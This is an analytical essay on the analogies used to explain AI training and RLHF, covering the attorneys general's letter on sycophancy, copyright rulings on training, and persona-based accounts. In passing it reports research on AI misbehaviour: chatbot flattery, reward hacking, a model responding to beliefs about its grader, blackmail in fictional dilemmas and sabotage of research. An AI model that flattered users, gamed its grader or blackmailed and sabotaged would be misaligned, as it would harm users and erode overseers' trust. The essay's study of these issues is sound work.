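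Researchers often describe technology in human-like terms. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measured such wording in about 600,000 abstracts from computer science and statistics. The method hides a word such as "system" or "model" and has a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". By this measure, human-like wording increased steadily between 2007 and 2023. It was more common in papers about language models, and more common still in news headlines about research. Cheng and colleagues also note that such wording can give readers an intuition for unfamiliar technology. These findings don't show what the researchers who wrote the abstracts believed.

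Researchers can reasonably say that they use these words as shorthand. An engineer who says a model "wants" to end every answer with a question usually means that it gives such endings a high probability, and can say so if asked. Talking this way can also be useful. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that treating some systems as if they had beliefs and goals is the most effective way to predict their behavior. They also warn, as McDermott did, that experts who talk like this can assume a system has the very understanding or agency that is in dispute.

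LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, are much less forgiving. They coin the word "glosslighting" for giving a familiar word a narrow technical meaning, benefiting from its everyday associations, and falling back on the technical meaning when somebody objects. One of their examples is a well-known paper on having models write out intermediate steps before answering, which leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, though its title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning". Another is a footnote in which researchers explain that they use words such as "thought" and "deception" without implying any equivalence with people. LaCroix and colleagues see this footnote, which a defender of shorthand would call responsible, as part of the problem, because the psychological words keep their everyday associations while the footnote protects the writers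 from criticism.

They make a similar point about "alignment". To the public, the word suggests harmony between AI and human values, but in practice it often means success at a much narrower task, such as preference learning. A developer can call a model aligned because annotators preferred its answers, even if the annotators disagreed about what a good answer was.

LaCroix and colleagues call ambiguity strategic if its misleading effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, whether or not researchers intend to deceive. Their case therefore depends on readers actually being misled, and Hou and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that one encounter with human-like wording changes opinions much. But those participants were members of the public reading about AI in general. LaCroix and colleagues also worry about investors, officials and other researchers, who see these terms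 constantly and make decisions that depend on them.

The confusion over reward hacking doesn't fit either side's account very well. Nobody seems to have gained from it, so it wasn't glosslighting. But the defence of shorthand depends on experts always being able to return to the precise meaning, and here the technical definition was itself ambiguous. A better safeguard is to replace the word with a description of what happened and see whether the argument still works. In this case the argument becomes "The program returned stored answers, so the model is pursuing its reward signal", which isn't convincing to anyone.

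Comparisons with human learning have also led to useful methods. In curriculum learning, engineers order training tasks from easy to hard, as a school does. This can help in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model attempts each problem 16 times and a program marks every attempt right or wrong. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 16 fail about 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from identical scores. With a 50% chance, the 16 attempts almost always include both right and wrong answers, so the model can learn from the difference in scores.

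A problem that the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it fails 99% of the time, because in both cases the 16 scores are usually identical. An engineer using this method should therefore drop easy questions once the model gets them right nearly every time, whereas a teacher may keep setting a few to build a pupil's confidence.

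## What happens when courts and officials reason from teaching?

Judges are less free than engineers to drop an analogy when it stops being useful, because in countries such as the United States and Britain much of the law develops by comparing new cases with old ones. If a judge accepts that training a model is like teaching a person, that comparison can become part of a ruling.

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, describes how metaphors influence policy. A metaphor can attract engineers to a technology, as "computer on wheels" reportedly did for electric cars, and it can influence which academics study the effects. It can put a problem on regulators' agenda or keep it off, and make some remedies seem more natural than others. Judges and legislators can also use it to fit a new technology under an old law. Maas says the US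 military's treatment of the internet as a "cyberspace", another domain of conflict like land or sea, supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, including an alien, a weapon and the new electricity. None of them is a student, although "mind children" comes close. But in 2025 American officials described AI training in terms of human approval, and two federal judges disagreed about whether it resembles teaching children to write.

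### A letter about flattery

On 9 December 2025, 42 Attorneys General (2025) from US states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot output. The officials linked this output to several deaths, to hospital admissions for psychosis and to harm to children. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under its consumer protection laws.

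They define a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". They add that it may do this by exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving its answers. This definition assumes the model has a goal, like that of a student who has worked out what the examiner likes. But training can produce flattery without such a goal, and the experiments that found a model responding to beliefs about its grader came only the following year.

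The goal makes little practical difference, though, because everything the attorneys general ask for would apply equally to a model that flatters people out of habit. They also accept that developers may not have intended the flattery.

The definition and the rest of the letter leave out the reward model and its own quirks. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* simplified the definition further by reporting that sycophantic output exploits quirks in users. That is sometimes true, since a user who presses a thumbs-up button is also an evaluator.

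The attorneys general's wording more likely came from OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update than from a classroom analogy. They cite that account, and much of their definition closely follows it, including the phrases about validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. There is no evidence that a classroom analogy produced the wording.

Their description of the cause is also fairly good for a legal letter. They write that RLHF is known to encourage answers that match users' beliefs at the expense of truth, and they cite research led by Mrinank Sharma. They also give the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward as an example of what can go wrong. Their description is weaker when they warn against giving RLHF "too much influence", which suggests that the problem was the amount of RLHF. According to OpenAI, the problem was the balance between reward signals, which a team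 could correct by giving users' ratings less weight, without using less RLHF.

### What the sixteen demands would change

The attorneys general made 16 numbered demands, which the table sorts by what each would act on. A few have several parts, and the table sorts each of those by the part closest to training.

| What the demands would act on | What the companies would have to do | Number of demands |
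|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Train everyone who provides RLHF in the company's policies on sycophantic and delusional output | 1 |
| Training data and methods | Publish the changes made after finding such output, and report on datasets and sources | 2 |
| The finished model and its output | Test before release, publish the results, warn users, recall dangerous models and protect children, among other things | 9 |
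| The company itself | Keep revenue out of safety decisions, name responsible executives, allow outside audits and protect people who raise concerns | 4 |

Training annotators is a sensible response to flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured flattering answers no more often than people did, so annotators who learned to mark flattery down could improve the data. This training would do less about jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favoured more than people did.

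It also wouldn't address the attorneys general's example, because the thumbs-up data came from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI can't require them all to take a course. Training annotators also wouldn't fix a problem that comes from an AI judge, although engineers could put the same policy into the judge's instructions.

None of the demands would directly change the reward signal. The attorneys general could have asked developers to measure how often a reward model scores a flattering wrong answer above a blunt correct one, or to disclose how much weight they give users' ratings. They come closest in part of the ninth demand, which asks companies to publicise "specific, documented changes to training data, fine-tuning, and evaluation frameworks" once they have detected a problem. That would tell outsiders what a company had changed, but it wouldn't require any particular change.

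This omission may be reasonable. A rule about what chatbots tell people still works if a developer switches from a reward model to direct preference optimisation, or to a method not yet invented. The second demand, for safety tests before release, would have addressed a gap in OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update. Someone who fully understood preference training might still have written a similar list.

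The list shows clearer signs of a different analogy, AI as a consumer product. The attorneys general mention the duties to warn of risks and to avoid marketing defective products. They want companies to use proven recall procedures, such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall checklist. Maas warns that treating AI as a product can divert attention from risks that arise during development, and more than half of these demands do concern the finished model. But the attorneys general also tell companies to prevent such output while they train and test their models.

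Even the demand to train annotators needn't come from the idea that annotators are teachers, because officials often require staff training when they think a company has behaved badly.

The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026 and to arrange meetings, according to a State of Connecticut press release. It isn't clear how the companies responded. The Epoch Times' *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* reported that Google and Character Technologies had not answered its request for comment, while 9to5Mac was waiting to see whether Apple would respond. The attorneys general had asked for answers by email, so companies may have made unpublished commitments.

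### Schoolchildren and competing books

The comparison with teaching had a more visible role in two copyright cases from June 2025. Both concern training on books, which happens mainly in pretraining, rather than training on preferences. One judge wrote that "further steps refining the LLM are not at issue", and the other described later training only briefly. The cases are therefore not evidence that the classroom analogy for RLHF misled a court.

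American copyright law allows copying without permission if the use is fair. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the person copied, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor tends to favour a "transformative" use, meaning one with a new purpose or character.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, some from pirate websites, and using them to train the models behind Claude. They argued that this training would lead to an explosion of books competing with their own. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California assumed that it would, but held that this didn't count against Anthropic because copyright law doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. He wrote that their complaint was no different from objecting that "training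 schoolchildren to write well" would produce competing works.

Alsup relied on the fact that pupils who read good books learn to write new ones. Those new books may take readers away from the old ones without copying them. On this view, the number of competing books doesn't matter as long as none infringes copyright.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called this an "inapt analogy." Thirteen authors had sued Meta over the books used to train its Llama models. A child who learns to write becomes one more writer, who still needs time and creativity for each book, whereas a company that trains a model makes a product that one person could use to generate "countless competing works" with a tiny fraction of the effort.

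Judge Chhabria thinks the number of competing books matters a great deal, because copyright is meant to preserve people's incentive to create. He wrote that cheap AI-generated novels probably wouldn't affect sales of Agatha Christie's books, but might prevent the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to keep writing. He calls this harm market dilution.

Both companies nevertheless won on the question of training. Evidence of sales lost to new, non-infringing books would not have helped the authors under Alsup's reasoning, but it could have defeated Meta under Chhabria's. The authors suing Meta hardly raised the point and offered no data, and Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales in the period just after Llama 3 came out.

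Chhabria pointed out that the authors hadn't shown that Llama could write whole books, or that AI-generated books competed with their own, which included a comic memoir and a study of domestic violence. Nor had they shown how many sales they would lose to such competition, or compared Llama with a model trained without copyrighted books, which might flood the market almost as well. Evidence on these points would be more useful to a court than further argument about whether a model resembles a child.

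### The authors used the comparison too

In the Anthropic case, the authors themselves argued that using books to train Claude was like using them to train a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. Readers may have to pay to get hold of a book, he wrote, but it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

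In the Meta case, a group of law professors who supported the authors argued that if training a model on a book is like a person reading it, then Meta used the books for their ordinary purpose, and its use was not transformative. So the comparison can hurt an AI company when a judge considers the purpose of the copying, but help it when a judge considers competition.

Chhabria responded by imagining a professor who copies a book for a student, and saw two important differences. A model learns statistical patterns by predicting words and being adjusted billions or trillions of times, which isn't how people read. The professor also helps one student, while anybody can use Meta's tool, which could multiply creative work far more than teaching individuals does.

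The difference in scale helped Meta here because it made the copying more transformative, but it also made market dilution a threat. Chhabria's reasoning is consistent, since judges assess purpose and market harm separately. But a judge therefore can't settle a fair use case by deciding once and for all whether training is like teaching.

### What a student may copy

A month before these rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) rejected the argument that training is inherently transformative because it resembles human learning. The Office pointed out that the law doesn't let people copy whatever they like in order to learn. A student can't rely on fair use to copy every book in a library, and has to buy or borrow them. It added that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas AI training involves "perfect copies" and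 produces a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale.

The point about the library is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on any claim about how models work. It is also consistent with Alsup's ruling. He treated training as fair use but refused to excuse Anthropic's collection of over seven million pirated copies. A school that stole its textbooks would be in a similar position, even if it taught well. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for about $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

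The point about memory is weaker because it compares what a person remembers with the files in a company's dataset, when the closer equivalent of memory is what the trained model can reproduce. How much a model can reproduce seems to vary. For the purposes of the ruling, Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised books almost word for word. In the Meta case, neither side's expert got Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. Chhabria noted that Meta had given its models extra training to stop them from repeating such text. A later stage of training therefore affected the facts of the case, even though the dispute was about books.

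The Office also accepted market dilution as a possible harm. The advocacy group Public Knowledge criticized this in *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*, using the example of a creative writing class. If a student reads the assigned novels and later publishes a book, that book competes with the novels, so a theory that counts competition against fair use seems to count it against the class too.

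This objection works well against a rule that treats all competition as harm. It works less well against Chhabria's version, which allows a small amount of indirect competition and matters only when a technology can produce millions of new works, far more than a writing class normally would.

### Later rulings

In September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the legal research company Ross had used 2,243 summaries from its competitor Westlaw to help train a search tool. Ross argued that its customers never saw the summaries. The judges found that the training served the same purpose as Westlaw, which is to help researchers find relevant law. They called the use "minimally transformative, at best" and ruled against Ross.

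The reasoning Brinsa describes depends on the purpose of the copying and whether Ross needed to do it. The judges could reach that result without deciding whether training is like learning. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that they also stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Alsup had declined to rely on the lower court's decision against Ross for much the same reason, so the appeal doesn't settle the argument about schoolchildren.

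Copyright owners hope that the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters* will carry over to generative AI. Madigan (2026) expresses this view in the title *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief that the defendants are wrong to rely on either of the 2025 rulings.

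### How could anyone tell that a comparison changed the outcome?

One test of the comparison is whether the argument works without it. After mentioning schoolchildren, Alsup states that copyright law doesn't protect authors against competition, and cites a 1992 case about video games. Wakefield, Hayes and colleagues, in *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, consider the result consistent with that case. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, reports the ruling on competing works without mentioning schoolchildren. The comparison therefore probably illustrated a rule that Alsup would have applied anyway. It may still have made the difference in scale easier to overlook.

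Judges of the same court took opposite views of the comparison in the same week, but we can't tell from the two rulings whether the comparison affected the outcomes. Each judge may have accepted or rejected it because of an existing view of the law, and they had different evidence before them.

An experiment could give judges or law clerks the same case file, with the passage about schoolchildren in only half the copies, and ask whether competing books should count as market harm. The experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus suggest any effect would be modest, though they tested members of the public. Drafts would also be good evidence if a judge's conclusion changed soon after the comparison first appeared in them.

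Maas's historical cases mostly lack this kind of evidence. They show policies that fit the metaphors in use, but the US might well have created a military command for computer networks whatever metaphor it had used for them. Maas does caution that a metaphor's influence isn't absolute.

The useful evidence about the attorneys general's letter would be its earlier drafts and the advice officials received. A draft might show that they considered a demand about reward models and dropped it for practical reasons. Someone could also ask the people who wrote the letter where they thought the score in RLHF came from. If they believed annotators scored every answer themselves, that would help explain why they asked for better-trained annotators and never mentioned the reward model.

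## Would another analogy do better?

Other popular explanations of training involve dog biscuits, breeding, chisels and basketball coaches. A fair comparison should hold them all to the same requirements. An analogy for RLHF should include a grader that imitates people imperfectly, enough attempts to expose that grader's faults, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training it describes should change the learner without giving reasons, and it shouldn't assume that the learner wants a high score.

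### Dogs, with and without biscuits

Dog training is probably the most familiar alternative. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer rejects it because a model never receives anything like the dog's biscuit. But it has the advantage over the classroom analogy of not suggesting that a model receives comments on its work, since a trainer can't tell a dog why its last attempt was better.

But the owner watches the dog and hands out the biscuits, so nothing corresponds to the reward model. We could add a dispenser that releases a biscuit whenever a camera detects the dog's hindquarters near the floor. The dog might then learn to lie down instead of sitting, which is a fair picture of reward hacking. Few people have trained a dog this way, though, so the analogy would save them little effort because they would have to learn about the machine too. Like the classroom analogy, it also assumes that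 the learner wants the reward, since dogs want biscuits.

Ringer prefers selective breeding because it doesn't need that assumption. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, prefers it for a different reason. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe and compares training to natural selection. Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately, as breeders shape a breed. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail at abilities far beyond ours.

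Breeding also illustrates pressure on a grader well. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs selected for flat faces, which judges and buyers liked, and got dogs that struggle to breathe. The written standard at a dog show stands in for what makes a good dog, so it is a rough counterpart to the reward model, though nobody fitted it to thousands of owners' choices. A breeder who thinks a line has changed too much can cross it back to the original stock, which is the closest any of these analogies comes to a drift penalty.

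The best objection is that breeding describes genetic algorithms better than gradient descent, the family of methods that adjusts a network's weights by calculating which way to move each one. A genetic algorithm keeps the highest-scoring candidates, mixes them and alters the results at random. Likewise, a breeder can succeed without knowing how a dog's brain makes it sit. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, calculates how every weight affects the probability of the answer. In a network with 7 billion weights, a small random change typically shifts that probability about a hundred-thousandth as much as an equally large change in the best direction, and half the time it shifts it the wrong way.

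The objection is right about how the weights change, but it weakens the other half of the comparison less, because neither a breeder nor the algorithm needs to know why an attempt scored well. One reader of Ringer's essay suggested a more accurate story, in which somebody examines the dog's brain after it sits, alters the brain to make sitting more likely, erases the dog's memories and asks it to sit again. This story wouldn't help a beginner much, since nobody has any experience of such a procedure.

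### Chisels and coaches

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner compares training to carving rather than to teaching an animal, writing that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". This avoids two of the classroom's main faults, because it doesn't imply that the model wants to become what training makes it or that anyone explains anything to it. Carving also suggests that the starting material limits the result, which is roughly true of a pretrained model.

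A sculptor, however, sees where each cut lands. Engineers choose the prompts and the grader, and then an algorithm changes billions of weights that nobody inspects one by one. Sculpting also has no grader, and the stone makes no attempts, whereas a policy has to write a good answer before training can reinforce it. The most serious objection is that thinking of a model as carved stone gives no reason to check whether its choices depend on what it believes its grader rewards, as a late checkpoint's did in the experiments on o3.

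*How we teach AI models* (Robinson, 2026) compares training a model to becoming the best basketball player in the world. A person could read everything ever written about the game, or play 10,000 games and review the film. Pretraining corresponds to the reading, supervised fine-tuning to studying film of great players, and reinforcement learning to playing simulated games with a coach's feedback. The 10,000 games give a better sense of scale than a term's essays do. Robinson also warns that models don't learn exactly as people do, and that they stop learning when training ends.

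The weakest part of Robinson's basketball analogy is the coach, who ideally watches you play and tells you what to fix. Ordinary reinforcement learning supplies something more like the final score, so coaching is a better match for the newer methods that use written critiques. Basketball also has rules that decide who won, so, like Karpathy's textbook problems, it fits training on answers that a program can check better than training on preferences. The analogy also suggests a learner who wants to win, as basketball players do. To explain AI judges, Robinson switches from basketball to exams with a marking rubric.

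### The rivals side by side

| Analogy | Grader differs from people | Pressure on the grader | Penalty for drift | Updates without reasons | No assumed motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom with an assistant | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Dog training with treats | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Selective breeding | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Carving with a chisel | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
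| Coaching | No | Partly | No | No | No |

The breeding analogy does better, and it's probably the best correction for someone who already believes that models crave high scores. But it would make a poor first explanation of RLHF because it leaves out the second network that stands in for people's judgement, which the classroom analogy's teaching assistant makes easy to grasp.

The list also favours breeding because it covers only the training procedure, not what a trained model can do with a sentence of English.

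### What a pupil can do that a dog can't

In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a language model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. An analogy with dog training would leave this out, because a dog can't learn a habit from a description of itself.

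*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses this result to argue that people can sensibly reason about AI assistants much as parents and teachers reason about children. According to the paper, a network learns to imitate many characters from human text during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper predicts the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

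Researchers have trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people. This wider change makes sense if we think of the model as a character, since somebody who quietly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious. The change disappeared with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a school play, in which a child praised for playing a bully learns to act.

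The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related argument in November 2025, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He points out that evolution couldn't have aimed people's motives directly at spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept. A language model, by contrast, has to understand words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" early on, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. The same contrast counts against the breeding analogy, since wolves had no concept of a good pet.

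A model can understand honesty without caring about it, and Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models, if they have any, are very strange. But his essay mainly argues that a strange model may still be safe enough for many purposes. Image classifiers, for example, misread some doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but they can still be reliable in ordinary use. So the argument is a reason to test predictions based on human pupils, but not to rely on them untested.

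Marks and colleagues also discuss cases that fit their account badly. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then apologised. Marks and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network is simulating its character badly. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the theory and odd behaviour can be attributed to bad simulation. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains.

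### Training on written principles

If models resemble pupils in this respect, training them on stated principles should affect how they behave in situations the training didn't cover. Anthropic relies on this to some extent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and says that the document plays "a crucial role" in training. Carlsmith joined Anthropic after writing the 2025 essay, so the essay and the constitution are not independent support for the idea.

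Kutasov and colleagues tested the approach by training a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail in a fictional dilemma fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The team also used the constitution to prepare example conversations in which the assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas. Claude rewrote each draft answer using the relevant section. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% for models trained on the drafts.

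These results don't isolate the effect of explaining a principle, because the stories show good conduct as well as the reasons for it, and the researchers aren't sure which features of the stories mattered. They also found that, in a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage research, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This finding fits a character better than a pupil, since children don't usually become less honest when a teacher calls them by the wrong name.

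*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) describes a method that pairs each training prompt with a set of principles drawn at random from a large pool, so the model can't succeed by memorising any one set. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against each principle and revises it. The researchers then tested the model on principles and subjects absent from training, and report that the skill carried over. A pupil who can follow a new marking scheme on first reading does something similar. However, an AI judge did much of the assessment, and it may have faults of its own, even though the researchers had checked it against people.

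Written principles don't remove the older problem either. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards where training encourages it. So a developer might use experience with pupils to predict how a model will respond to a principle, and still be badly wrong about how 100,000 scored attempts will change it.

### Barak's case against all of them

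Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who now works on alignment at OpenAI, distrusts every claim that AI is just like something else. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), he argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and that people understand it too poorly to make confident predictions from a comparison.

One of Barak's examples is the "stochastic parrot", a description of language models as systems that stitch together likely words without reference to meaning. Barak accepts that this is literally true of what training rewards. By that standard, the largest GPT-3 model was only slightly better than a version with 13 billion parameters, giving the correct next token a probability of roughly 17.7%, compared with 14%. Someone who relied on the parrot analogy would have expected a small difference in subtraction too, but the largest model got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions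 right and the smaller one got 9.2%.

Barak thinks human learning is a better metaphor for deep learning than statistics is, but distrusts both. If deep learning were like human learning, teaching from easy to hard should help a great deal, but in 2023 Barak had yet to see a convincing demonstration. This approach, called curriculum learning, can help in reinforcement learning, though for reasons unrelated to a pupil's confidence.

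In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), Barak agrees that models can gain a lot from examples of good human behaviour in their training data, but doubts that it's best to make a model resemble a person. Copies of a model don't share memories, and many run only long enough to finish one small task, with no information about its purpose. One reader replied that Anthropic isn't trying to make Claude resemble a person in those respects, and asked Barak to name an unsuitable trait. That seems a fair answer about design, but it doesn't help with prediction, because a teacher's intuitions come from pupils who remember earlier lessons.

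An article in Lawfare criticises the constitution's aim for Claude to be "a good person", arguing that the familiar moral vocabulary misrepresents the model and makes it easier to market and trust. Experiments by Inie and colleagues showed that the evidence that human-like wording increases trust is weak, so the objection about misrepresentation is the stronger of the two.

Barak uses metaphors when teaching and doesn't want people to give them up, but advises claiming only that some aspect of AI is like something else. Breeding can then illustrate selection by score, the teaching assistant can illustrate the reward model, and a character in a story can illustrate how some lessons spread. An engineer can easily switch between these analogies, but a beginner with five minutes probably can't, so a single explanation with fewer faults would still be useful.

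### A repaired classroom

The classroom can accommodate most of the missing parts without becoming much longer:

> Imagine a writing class in which teachers compare pairs of essays and pick the better one without giving reasons. Engineers build a marking machine that predicts the teachers' choices, with some mistakes, and then leave it unchanged. The student is a computer program that writes hundreds of thousands of essays. The machine scores each one, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program to make essays like the high-scoring ones more likely. An essay loses marks if the program has become much more likely to write it than it was at the start of term. The program gets no comments and keeps no record of its marks. After so many attempts, it may end up writing essays that the machine overrates, whether or not it is trying to get high marks.

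Even this version gets some things wrong. The teachers seem to agree with one another, but annotators often don't. The marking machine seems to come from outside the class, but a reward model is usually built from the same pretrained model as the student, or a similar one. Some teams also update the reward model partway through training, and teams that use direct preference optimisation don't have one.

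The word "student" may still suggest ambition, and the warning about motive comes only at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's early experiments suggest that the warning should come sooner, since a metaphor had more influence when it came first. But putting the warning first would confuse readers, because it would deny a motive before they know about the student. An experiment could compare the two orders by asking readers whether the program wants good marks.

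The largest omission is pretraining, the reading the program did before term began. A reader who doesn't know about it can't tell why the program could write an essay at all, why it might know anything about marking machines, or why training it on a written principle could change what it does.
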